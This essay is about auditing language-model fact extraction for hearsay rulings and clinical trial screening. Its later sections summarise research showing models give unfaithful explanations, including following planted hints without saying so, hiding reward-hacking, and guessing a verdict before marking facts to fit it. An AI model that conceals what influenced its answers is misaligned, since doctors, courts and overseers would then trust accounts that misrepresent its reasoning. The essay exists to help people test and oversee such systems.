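The LegalBench test set has 41 items that are hearsay and 53 that are not. If exactly one condition were false in each of the 53, this hypothetical system would get 88% of its verdicts right. It would also get 95% of its assertions right, but only 77% of its files would have every assertion right, so verdict accuracy does not measure the accuracy of the record.

A stored mistake that doesn't affect the verdict now can cause a wrong verdict later. Suppose the model wrongly stored that Arthur made his remark in court. The verdict is still correctly "not hearsay", so checking only verdicts would miss the error. If a party then offers the same remark to prove that Mary robbed the bank, and someone updates only the assertion about the remark's purpose, the old mistake will produce the wrong verdict.

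Errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that misidentifies the speaker may get three predicates wrong in one file and none in the next. If each predicate is right 95% of the time, the share of fully correct files is between 75%, when no two errors fall in the same file, and 95%, when errors always occur together. The predicates also differ in difficulty, and an average of 95% could include one that is right only 80% of the time.

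### Designing an audit

The easiest part of an audit is checking a random sample of stored assertions against their source passages, which finds invented and misread facts. The sample should include "false" and "unknown" answers, and a minimum number of assertions for each predicate. Otherwise, a few hundred easy entries about patients' ages could hide a serious problem with the entries about anticoagulants. Assertions from the same chart tend to share errors, so checking 300 assertions from 300 charts reveals more than checking 300 from ten.

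To find missed facts, reviewers have to reread a sample of whole sources without seeing the model's output, because someone who has already seen "no anticoagulant" may search less carefully for one. Each reviewer gets the chart and the list of predicates, answers every one, and only then compares the answers with the file. The benchmark in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) has a similar design, in which two readers labelled 380 clinical notes for the presence or absence of 29 conditions. Since every note has a reference answer for every condition, a condition the model overlooks counts against it.

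Human reviewers miss things too. In *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested TrialGPT 2.0, a new version of the trial-matching program, at a hospital board that looks for trials for cancer patients. The software and the clinical reviewers searched separately for 27 cases, and the board then chose from both lists. Trials that the routine process had missed made up 69% of the board's final recommendations. Searching almost 1,900 trials is a different task from reading one chart, but the result is a reason not to assume that the human answer is correct. When a blind reviewer and the model disagree, someone should recheck the passage.

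Two reviewers should read at least part of the sample independently. Simple percentage agreement flatters them when errors are rare, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

`κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

If both reviewers accept 95% of the assertions, they will agree on 90.5% by chance alone, so actual agreement of 97% gives a kappa of only 0.68. In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, two reviewers reached a kappa of 0.83 on eligibility, and a third settled the seven cases they could not resolve. A low kappa on one predicate usually means its plain-English description is unclear, so the expert should rewrite the description before anyone attributes the problem to the model.

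### Cases the software screened out

Rejected patients need a separate sample because trial staff do not normally look at them again. An audit of accepted patients alone would find wrong inclusions but miss every wrong exclusion. A similar limit applied at most sites in Fang and colleagues, where clinicians labelled only trials that the software had ranked near the top, up to ten per case, and so could not find a good trial further down. For 100 referrals to the National Cancer Institute, they labelled all nine trials on the list, so they could also find good trials that the software had ranked low.

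Suppose reviewers reread the charts of 300 randomly chosen rejected patients and find no wrong exclusions. If the true error rate were 1%, this would happen about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 1%, which allows for about 100 wrong exclusions at a hospital that has rejected 10,000 patients. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the reviewers would need to check about 3,000 charts and find no wrong exclusions. The result applies only to the model and prompts that produced the sampled rejections, so the hospital has to draw a new sample after changing either.

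Courts have accepted a similar check in document disclosure, where parties to a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents and often use software to sort millions of them. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), an American judge approved a plan under which lawyers would read a random sample of 2,399 documents that the software had discarded. A later order, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), called for a sample of 2,000 discarded documents, mixed with others that reviewers had already classified. The expert reading them was not to know which group each document came from. A hospital could copy this by mixing rejected and accepted charts.

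The standard that satisfies a court may be too low for a clinical trial. A party to a lawsuit only has to make a reasonable search, and a missing email may matter little if ten others prove the same point. But handling other patients correctly does not help a patient who was wrongly excluded.

Disclosure lawyers also know that a low error rate among discarded documents can be misleading. Suppose software discards 100,000 documents, of which 1% are relevant, and keeps 1,000 relevant ones. It has lost half of the relevant documents, although 99% of its rejections were correct. A trial for a rare disease has the same problem, because few patients are suitable.

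### The Cleveland Clinic study

Cleveland Clinic's *AI Can Reliably Unlock EHR Data to Determine Clinical Trial Eligibility* describes such an audit on real charts. The clinic's researchers tested Dyania Health's Synapsis AI on a trial for transthyretin amyloidosis, a rare disease in which protein deposits stiffen the heart. The software read 1,476 records and assessed 32 criteria for each patient. Ten of the criteria used only structured fields such as laboratory values, four relied on the language model alone, and 18 combined the two.

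The researchers checked the model's answers to 77 questions about each of 100 randomly sampled patients against physicians' reviews. The model got 7,409 of the 7,700 answers right (96.2%), but it got all 77 right for only 12 patients. The average was about three errors per patient. If the errors had been independent, about five patients would have had no errors, so the errors clustered somewhat.

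The decisions about patients were better than those files might suggest. Investigators considered 43 of the system's 46 proposed matches appropriate. Routine screening had missed 29 of the 30 patients who were ready to be recruited. Physicians reviewed a random sample of 200 rejections and upheld 198, which Cleveland Clinic reports as a negative predictive value of 99%.

Two errors in 200 give an estimated rate of 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The software rejected more than 1,400 patients, so it probably excluded about 14 wrongly, and plausibly between 2 and 50. If those patients were suitable, 14 would be about a quarter of all the suitable patients in the hospital's records, and 50 would be more than half. A larger sample of rejections would have narrowed this range considerably.

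The total number of rejections is slightly unclear. Cleveland Clinic gives it as 1,446, which equals the 1,476 records minus the 30 patients who were ready to recruit. Subtracting the 46 matches instead leaves 1,430. The difference hardly affects the estimate, but an auditor would want to know exactly which patients were in the pool.

Reviewers judged all of the system's justifications interpretable without further chart review. That helps a busy coordinator, but it doesn't show that the justifications are accurate. A clear justification can cite the wrong date, and a reader would have to open the chart to find the error.

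The hospital's researchers wrote the scoring guide together with the vendor. Cleveland Clinic Ventures is also an investor in Dyania Health (Clinical Research News, *AI Tool Adding Speed and Diversity to Cleveland Clinic Trials*, 2026). These ties are a good reason to repeat the study at a hospital with no stake in the company, though they don't invalidate the results.

### Accuracy on single criteria and whole trials

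Earlier results also show higher scores for single criteria than for complete decisions. *Cohort Discovery* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language models in trial recruitment, describes a system for six stroke trials that reached an F1 of 0.91 on individual criteria and 0.81 on whole trials. It also reports a GPT-4 system with an F1 of 0.93 on a public test of 13 criteria. Another system answered 92.7% of eligibility questions correctly for a single trial, compared with 89.1% for trained staff without a medical licence. These systems used models that are now two or three generations old, so the gap between criteria and whole trials will stay relevant longer than the scores.

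In the pancreatic cancer study, the models also disagreed with the human reviewers more often on longer criteria. An auditor could therefore take extra samples from long criteria, and an expert could use length to help decide which criteria to split.

A larger study covered 3,804 cancer patients over 12 months. CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026), a commentary on the study, reports an F1 of 0.82 for a system that checks a model's extractions against a structured map of cancer knowledge. The reference was the judgment of two oncologists, whose kappa was 0.92. The commentary also breaks down the errors:

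| Cause | Share of errors | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about time | 32% | The passage and the date of the note |
| Missing structured data | 28% | The whole chart, and perhaps the patient |
| Ambiguity and negation | 18% | The passage with its surrounding lines |
| Errors in converting scanned pages to text | 12% | The original image |
| Wrong match to a standard medical term | 10% | The passage and the definition of the term |

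The last column is an inference from the causes, not a finding of the study. The largest group presents the same difficulty as "stopped last week". Checking quotations can miss errors in scanned pages. If the conversion turned a 5 into an 8, the entry will still match the converted text. A reviewer has to compare the entry with the scan or fax, so the hospital must keep the image as well as the text the model received.

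### VERDICT's 59 disagreements

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* attributes 31 of the 59 cases in which VERDICT disagreed with its public test set, TREC 2021, to gaps in the chart. It also gives causes for the other 28.

| Cause | Pairs | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| VERDICT filled a gap in the chart differently from the reference | 31 | Unclear, because the test set has no policy for gaps |
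| The reference label reflects general relevance, not strict eligibility | 14 | Mostly in the label |
| VERDICT formalised a criterion wrongly | 10 | In the encoded rule |
| VERDICT enforced a criterion that no chart can settle | 3 | In the choice of criteria |
| The inclusion criteria were missing from the input | 1 | In the source text |

VERDICT agreed with the reference in 84% of the 363 pairs. Counting the 45 pairs attributed to the first two causes as correct raises the figure to 96%. This is a generous estimate because the researchers were classifying their own system's errors, but the difference shows how much the result depends on the labels.

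None of the five causes is a misread chart. VERDICT may never have misread one in a way that changed the decision, or such errors may have been counted under another cause. The researchers warn that evidence extraction remains an important source of error. They traced only the disagreements, so some of the 304 decisions that matched the reference may also rest on wrong assertions, like the "not hearsay" verdicts in the arithmetic.

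A separate audit checked the formalised criteria against their source text, not against patients' files. A different language model from the one that wrote the formulas judged whether each formula kept the original meaning, under a lenient standard that accepted reasonable paraphrases. It approved 1,088 of 1,092 individual conditions (99.6%), but only 328 of 348 complete criteria. The other 20 criteria, about one in 17, usually failed because the formula combined the conditions wrongly or mishandled a "not".

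The audit did not count a lost upper age limit as a wrong condition, because the remaining condition, "at least 18", was accurate. An auditor who checks only what is in the formula will not catch the missing upper limit of 65, just as checking quotations will not catch a missed fact.

A rare mistake can also do more damage than a common one. Only one of the 20 faulty criteria had a condition whose meaning had changed, but such changes caused five of the ten wrong decisions that came from formalisation. The two counts come from different samples, so the comparison is rough. A rare mistake can do this much damage partly because an error in a trial's criteria can affect every patient the software compares with that trial, while a misread chart affects one patient. An auditor should therefore check every criterion of a trial before sampling patients.

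### Recent results on hearsay

The latest hearsay scores all measure verdicts. Simpson and colleagues tested two Claude models on the full set of 94 LegalBench items, first letting each model answer alone and then using it only to extract facts for their rule engine:

| Model | Alone | Extracting facts for the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 86.2% |

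The model that was better at answering legal questions directly was slightly worse at extraction. The difference is only four items and may be due to chance, or the instructions may have suited Sonnet better. Either way, a court cannot choose a model for extraction based on how well it answers questions directly.

Small test sets make such comparisons unreliable. Sonnet and the engine scored 45 out of 47 in the main evaluation, with a 95% interval from 86% to 99%. The score for all 94 items implies only about 40 out of 47 (85%) on the other half, even though the team had used both halves to refine its instructions.

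*Trace2Policy* shows how an overall score can hide a collapse on one type of item. Its authors twice reworded their page of instructions on hearsay. The table shows how many of 64 items Claude Opus 4.6 got right with each version, as calculated from the percentages in *Trace2Policy*:

| Type of item | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken hearsay | 14 of 19 | 18 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
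| Conduct that asserts nothing | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Statement offered for another purpose | 13 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Statement made in court | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Written or non-verbal hearsay | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| All items | 57 of 64 | 55 of 64 | 59 of 64 |

The second version added a warning that statements about a speaker's state of mind are still hearsay. This corrected four errors on spoken hearsay, but the model also began to classify remarks like Arthur's as hearsay. The total fell by only two items, while accuracy on statements offered for another purpose fell from 93% to 50%. The third version fixed this by distinguishing what a statement reports from the fact that someone made it. Since errors on these same 64 items guided the changes, the final score probably overstates how well the instructions would work on new ones.

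Here the model gave the verdict itself and stored no assertions, but the descriptions in an extraction prompt could fail in the same way. A hospital or court that rewords a description should compare the results for each predicate and each type of case, on items it did not use when writing the new wording.

The highest hearsay score in Sadowski and Chudziak is an F1 of 89.7%, from GPT-5.2 when it drew the conclusion from paired predicates itself. With the reasoner, the best scores were 86.4% on hearsay, from GPT-5 Mini, and 86.8% on eligibility, from Qwen 3. All three scores measure verdicts. The researchers suggest that the reasoner added little on hearsay because errors in extraction dominate when the legal language is ambiguous. Two lawyers could test that explanation directly, with little work, by labeling the five predicates for all 94 items, or 470 answers each. LegalBench's categories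 already supply some of these labels, since every item in the "statement made in court" group should have "made out of court" stored as false.

### When the reference answer is doubtful

Most test sets in this field were originally built for a different purpose. TREC 2021, for example, evaluates search engines, and a trial can be worth showing to a doctor even if the patient fails one of its criteria. Ghosh and colleagues note that medical researchers have criticised the lack of a consistent definition of the correct answer in trial matching.

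The other test set for VERDICT is weaker still. Its original labels recorded whether a doctor might refer a patient to a trial, so a panel of five GPT-5 judges converted them into eligibility labels. A clinician then reviewed 32 of the 552 pairs. Agreement with the panel was 96.9% when ambiguous cases counted as agreement and 81.3% when they counted as half, which implies that about ten of the 32 pairs were ambiguous. That is too many to ignore, although the sample was stratified, so the proportion is not an estimate for the whole set.

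Fang and colleagues also note that a patient can be eligible for many trials while a clinician recommends only a few, for instance because a trial is purely diagnostic or conflicts with the treatment plan. If a hospital tested an eligibility classifier against clinicians' recommendations, it would record errors for patients who met every criterion, because even sound recommendations depend on more than eligibility.

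As with Martin's nod, the LegalBench labels follow the short hearsay test and ignore the exemptions. *FramingQA* (2026), which uses the same 94 items to study how a question's phrasing affects the answer, defends leaving out the exceptions as a deliberate choice for consistency across jurisdictions. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a court checking the accuracy of its own records needs answers written under its own version of the rule. Similarly, the eligibility data in Sadowski and Chudziak have no label for a statement that the criteria don't cover, so a model that correctly stored "not covered" would match neither label.

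## Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Two lawyers could confirm all five assertions about Martin's nod and still not know what led the model to make them. For the assertion "made out of court", the model's stated reason was that the nod took place at the scene, with an officer. The model wrote this reason in the same reply as the assertion because the prompt asked for one, and it may or may not be how the model reached the assertion.

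If a reviewer doubts the stated reason and asks the model why the officer mattered, the same doubt applies to the reply. The reply is probably weaker evidence than the original reason, because the model's input now includes its earlier answer and reason, and it can write something that fits them. A different model given the same file could do this too. To test this, the reviewer can change the stored answer to "made in court" and ask for the reason again. If the model justifies the altered answer just as fluently, its explanations reveal little about the original decision. The reviewer then needs evidence other than the model's account, either from changing the input and checking whether the answer changes or from examining the activity inside the model.

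### Plausible, supported and faithful reasons

Suppose a patient's chart contains the line "apixaban 5 mg twice daily, last tablet Monday". The extraction step stores "at a preventive dose" as false, quotes the line, and explains that 5 mg twice daily is a treatment dose. The reason is plausible if a reader finds it sensible, and supported if the quoted line backs the assertion. A doctor can check both in a minute. The reason is faithful only if the dose led the model to its answer.

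Suppose this model answers "false" for every patient on apixaban, perhaps because most of the charts it learned from described people taking the drug as treatment. It can still find a passage in this chart to support that answer. The quotation is exact and the reason is medically sound, but neither influenced the answer. Nobody will notice until the model gives the same answer for a chart that says 2.5 mg twice daily, a dose doctors often prescribe for prevention.

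A language model writes one word after another, so a reason written after the answer cannot have produced it. Asking for the reason first removes that objection, but it doesn't prove that the reason affected the answer, because the model might have given the same answer whatever reason it wrote.

Researchers use "faithful" in different senses. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) call a reasoning step faithful if a checking program finds that the right evidence supports it, and they train models by rewarding such steps. The training raised the share of these steps by 31.1% on the kinds of question it covered. This is useful, but a step can be supported by the right document and still play no part in producing the answer. A hospital that buys "faithful" software should ask whether the vendor measured the evidence for each step or whether the step affected the answer.

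Explanations that readers rate highly still need to be tested. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, a clinician gave the explanations of the trial matcher ZSPM an average of 4.25 out of 5 for how well their claims traced back to the chart. But in a test that used a different prompt, ZSPM changed its decision in only about a quarter of cases when the researchers removed the obstacles it had listed.

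### Changing the facts

The most direct test is to edit the chart and run the extraction step again. For the patient on 5 mg of apixaban, a reviewer could try these edits one at a time:

| Edit to the chart | Expected value of "at a preventive dose" | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mg becomes 2.5 mg, "for prevention" | True | The dose did not drive the answer |
| The dose disappears | Unknown | The model assumes a dose |
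| Monday becomes Tuesday | False | An irrelevant detail affects the answer |
| The patient's surname changes | False | The model may treat groups of patients differently |

The reviewer should first run the unedited chart several times, because answers can vary without any edit, and then run each edited chart the same number of times with the same model, prompt and settings. If the answer is "false" ten times out of ten at 5 mg and "true" ten times out of ten at 2.5 mg, the dose clearly affects the answer. If the answers don't change, the reviewer should look for a second mention of the dose, perhaps in a medication list, before concluding that the stated reason wasn't the real one.

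*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, with an exact quotation from the question for every step. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer.

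Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign, though not as proof, that many steps were afterthoughts. Exam questions tend to contain several clues to the same answer. One question in the study describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair, pale skin and unusual white blood cells, which together point to a rare syndrome. A model could rely on all of these clues and still reach the diagnosis without one of them. The study also found that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. But the models had answered 86 to 92% of the questions correctly, so the rate of corrections rests on only 8 to 14 questions per model. Average accuracy still fell by one to five points.

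The test should work better on an extraction step, where a single line often determines an assertion. If a tester deletes the only mention of a dose and the model still stores "more than preventive", no other clues can justify that value.

In the same study, the researchers also tested whether irrelevant facts influenced the models' answers. They showed each model three solved examples in which the right answer was always option B, followed by a question with a different right answer. The models wrongly chose B in only 1 or 2% of cases. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues had found that older models often followed such patterns and never mentioned them. This weakness seems to have shrunk, but a hospital can't assume that its own model ignores irrelevant details in charts.

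It takes less work to have the model choose the edit itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible so that its own answer would change, and then classified the edited version. The texts were film reviews and pairs of sentences in which one might follow from the other. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The models came from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so this trend is more informative now than the scores.

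They found that when the model first had to name the key evidence for its answer, its edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as important, but reversed its answer less often. This matters for anyone who designs an extraction prompt, because asking for a rationale made the explanations look more human but made them a less reliable guide to what the model would do.

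Training may help. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that the correlation between the influence a model predicted for changes to its input and their actual influence rose from near zero to over 0.66. The starting point is more worrying, because it means the untrained model could barely predict what would influence its output. Even a correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

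### Hints that the reason leaves out

Editing a cited fact tests whether a stated reason mattered. It can't reveal an influence that the reason leaves out, so researchers plant one:

1. Ask the question without a hint and store the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted one.
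4. Count how often the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

*CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model first answered correctly, so a switch to the wrong answer is hard to attribute to anything but the hint. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

Real charts contain hints too. A referral letter might end with "probably not suitable for the trial". If that remark leads the extraction step to store an ambiguous dose as too high, and the step cites only the dose, the record will not show the letter's influence.

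Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, carried out the best-known version of this test in 2025, using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Both models are now old. In a further experiment, models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

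Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases that he could judge from the text. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference.

The rate also depended on the kind of hint and the method used to judge the reasoning. In the table, "Claude judge" means Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other method accepted certain key phrases automatically and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

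| Source of the hint | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the grading software expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ by 43 points on the professor's opinion, probably because one of them counted a phrase such as "the professor believes" as an acknowledgement even if the reasoning did not depend on it. For DeepSeek-R1, Young's figure was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his judge was more lenient. A single acknowledgement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hints and the judge's instructions.

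The lowest figure under the Claude judge is the most relevant to a hospital. If a chart includes the result of an earlier screening, the model may repeat that result and give a medical reason for it. Software can prevent this by removing old screening results from the chart before the extraction step.

Many current models write a long stretch of reasoning before the answer. With a simpler keyword search, Young found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of these reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. He interprets the gap as suppression, but a more ordinary explanation is that answers are short and nobody had asked the models to list their influences. Either way, the reason stated beside an assertion is part of the answer, where the hint is more likely to be missing. A hospital should also store the longer reasoning if the provider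 supplies it. Even that record would be incomplete, because the reasoning can omit the hint too. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint, and in 11.8% of them neither text mentioned it.

Closed models did worse on medical questions. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to their exam questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude did in 51% of cases. Models trained to follow instructions might perhaps be expected to defer to such a blunt statement. Failing to mention the hint is harder to excuse, because a doctor who read only the explanation would think the answer came from the patient's symptoms.

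Anthropic describes the written reasoning of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, as "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". This is encouraging for people who monitor what a model is about to do, but it does not mean that the reasoning includes everything that influenced an answer. For an extraction step, only a test with the hospital's own prompts could establish that.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a missing hint may show only that an explanation is incomplete, since no short text can include everything that influenced a model. In their tests on three small models, at least 80% of the explanations failed the hint test, but many of those passed other tests. In one, replacing the whole written reasoning with three dots often changed the answer, so the reasoning had mattered even though it left out the hint.

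They also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor's hint, one model had a chance of almost 90% of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. This sounds better than it is. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of mentioning the hint, then

`1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.9`

gives a *p* of only about 13%. The other two models stayed below 50% even with 16 attempts, and extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern.

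The distinction between incomplete and false explanations is still fair, but how much it matters depends on what the explanation omits. An explanation that cites the dose but not the patient's age, which supported the same conclusion, is merely incomplete. One that omits the referral letter's opinion hides the one influence the patient would want to challenge. An audit trail also holds only one explanation per assertion, and the patient gets no benefit from the other 15 the model might have written.

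### Looking inside the model

All of these tests treat the model as a closed box. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, compare explanations with the numbers that a model computes internally while it produces an answer. Their method picks out the concepts that an explanation cites, checks whether each one was present or had an effect inside the model, and scores the explanation by the share that passed:

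`faithfulness = concepts that pass / concepts cited`

One of their examples concerns the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. A model that reasons in steps has to identify Ingmar Bergman before it can answer "Sweden". If its explanation names Bergman, the researchers look for Bergman in the model's internal activity just after it reads the film's title. They use a tool that has a language model describe this activity in words, which partly brings back the regress because that description also needs checking.

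The researchers tested three sizes of Gemma 2 and one Mistral model. Among correct answers, the share of explanations whose intermediate step also appeared in the model's internal activity ranged from 48% for the smallest Gemma to 69% for the largest. For the remaining correct answers, the models may have used a shortcut, such as a direct association between the film and Sweden, and then written out the steps a person would expect.

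To test explanations of classifications, the researchers find a pattern of activity in the model that corresponds to a concept, gradually subtract it, and measure whether the probability of the model's answer changes. When models classified legal documents correctly, 95% of the concepts in Mistral's explanations passed this test, compared with 53 to 59% for the Gemma models. On news articles, the middle-sized Gemma scored 96% and the largest only 74%, so bigger models did not reliably give more faithful explanations.

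A hospital or court could not yet apply NeuroFaith to its own files. It needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell closed models don't provide, and someone must first identify an internal pattern for every concept. Nobody has published one for "offered to prove the truth of what it asserts". A concept may also be present without having any effect, or have an effect in a form the tool cannot detect. The models tested are small and no longer current. NeuroFaith's main value for now is that it checks explanations against the model's internals instead of more text.

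Bhan and colleagues also tried to improve explanations by adjusting the model's internal activity directly. This made only about 9 to 11% of the unfaithful explanations faithful.

### VERDICT's flip test

A trial matcher usually gives reasons when it rejects a patient. If those are the real reasons, removing them should make the patient eligible. The paper on VERDICT, the matcher that leaves the decision to a solver, tests this on rejected patients in five steps.

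The researchers first collected the conditions the matcher had listed as decisive. A language model then edited the patient's chart as little as possible so that those conditions no longer prevented eligibility. A separate model checked that the edit addressed them, created no new barrier to eligibility and left the chart medically coherent. The researchers then ran the matcher again on each approved chart with the same prompt and counted how often its decision changed to "eligible".

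*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* reports these results. GPT-5 edited and checked the charts, and the matchers ran on GPT-4.1 unless the table lists another model. The last column corrects for invalid edits that GPT-5 failed to catch.

| Matcher | Approved edits | Decision reversed | After the clinician's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 866 | 65.0% | 72.7% |
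| TrialGPT | 599 | 61.1% | 55.3% |
| Step-by-step prompt, GPT-5 | 602 | 59.5% | 67.3% |
| LLMMATCH, asked what would have to change | 807 | 57.7% | 55.8% |
| LLMMATCH | 464 | 48.9% | 51.4% |
| ZSPM | 417 | 26.6% | 24.1% |
| VERDICT, reading the edited chart again | 388 | 84.3% | 80.9% |

The language-model matchers reversed their decisions in 27 to 65% of validated cases once every stated obstacle was resolved. In the rest, the patient would have been rejected again. Asking LLMMATCH directly what would have to change helped only a little.

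A failed reversal does not prove that the stated reason was invented, because the matcher may have rejected the patient on four grounds and listed only two. ZSPM's low score may also be partly due to the test, which counted only obstacles that the chart supported and excluded criteria that the chart did not settle. In each case, following the advice would not have worked for the patient.

One clinician reviewed a sample of the approved edits and judged roughly 80% of them valid, including 86 of 103 for the language-model matchers but only 7 of 15 for VERDICT. Correcting for invalid edits therefore leaves VERDICT's rate very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 56 to 95% that overlaps with the interval for the best language-model matcher. The results also depend on which model edits the charts. When GPT-4.1 edited and checked them, the language-model matchers reversed only 17 to 56% of their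 decisions.

Inside VERDICT's formal representation, the rate is 100% by construction, because the solver calculates which changes to the stored values would reverse the decision. This guarantee doesn't cover edits to the chart's text, because a language model has to read the new wording and may still store the old value. These errors, together with faulty edits, reduced the rate to 84.3% in practice.

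The guarantee also covers only the link between the stored values and the decision. A solver can prove that the dose was decisive for the exclusion, but it cannot show why the extraction step stored that dose. The reason stated beside the assertion therefore needs the same tests as before, even if the system's logic is perfect.

### When the model guesses the verdict first

Separating extraction from decision works only if the model extracts the facts without regard to the result. The five hearsay predicates resemble a textbook definition, and a capable model will recognise them even if the prompt never uses the word "hearsay". It may guess the verdict from the story and then mark the predicates to match. The reasoner would then derive a conclusion the model had already reached, and the file would look like careful analysis.

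Researchers found a related problem in concept bottleneck models, which predict an outcome only through named intermediate concepts. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. One of their models predicted features such as bone spurs from knee X-rays, then used only those predictions to grade the arthritis. In 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed that such predictions can carry information beyond the named concepts, which they called leakage. A score of 0.71 rather than 0.62 for "bone spur" might also encode something else about the knee, and the grading stage can learn to use it.

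An extraction step partly blocks this route because it stores "true" or "false" instead of a score and is not trained together with the reasoner. But a language model has already learned what hearsay is and what clinical trials are for, so its prediction of the outcome can influence each answer directly. For example, a model that predicts that Arthur's remark about the bank robbery is not hearsay might also mark "made out of court" as false, although he plainly spoke outside court.

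A court could test whether the stated reasons are the real ones by hiding the target class during extraction. It would remove "hearsay" from the prompt, give the predicates neutral names, and ask about each one in a separate call, mixed with questions from unrelated rules. It would then run the same items twice more, once with the class named in the prompt and once with a false hint about the verdict. The most useful items are those where exactly one predicate is false, because the other four answers should stay true.

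Suppose the court tries 50 remarks like Arthur's. The model wrongly marks "made out of court" as false for two remarks when the class is hidden and for nine when it is named. Since the remarks were the same, the seven extra errors suggest that knowledge of the rule is distorting the model's assertions. If the false hint raises the number further, the evidence for leakage is stronger. The court should repeat the runs to rule out ordinary variation.

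Hiding the target from the model is easier in trial screening. The extraction step can ask for the latest eGFR and its date without stating that the trial requires at least 45. A model that isn't given the threshold shouldn't be biased toward numbers on one side of it.

Hiding the target can reduce accuracy. VERDICT extracts patient information with each trial's conditions in view, having found this more accurate, and a model given a trial's conditions can search a long chart for the relevant facts. Separate calls also cost more and remove context that some predicates require. For example, judging whether a party offers a remark for its truth requires knowing the disputed issue. The model may also recognise a familiar test item however neutral the wording, so the check needs newly written items. A sensible compromise is to hide the target on a regular sample and investigate any predicate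 whose answers differ from those given with the target visible.

### Whether a true assertion is enough

A lawyer might reply that none of this matters if the assertion is true and the source supports it. Courts accept human experts on much the same terms. Rule 702 requires a doctor's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and a reliable method, but it doesn't require evidence of how the doctor's brain produced that opinion.

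People also report their own reasons unreliably. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right. They would have failed the hint test, because none mentioned the pair's position as a reason and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

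For facts that anybody can check, it doesn't matter whether the stated reason is the model's real one. If the entry gives an eGFR of 52 on July 2, the stated reason points to the right line of the laboratory report, and a nurse can confirm the number there without knowing how the model arrived at it. Most entries about ages, dates and test results can be checked this way.

Reviewing files one at a time can miss cases where the model applies different standards to different people. Suppose a trial requires patients who can attend follow-up visits, and two charts each mention one missed appointment. The model marks the patient who needs an interpreter as unable to attend and the other as able. It supports each decision with a quotation and a defensible reason, so a reviewer who reads each file separately would accept both. Only a comparison would reveal the pattern, for example by testing the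 model on charts that are identical except for the need for an interpreter.

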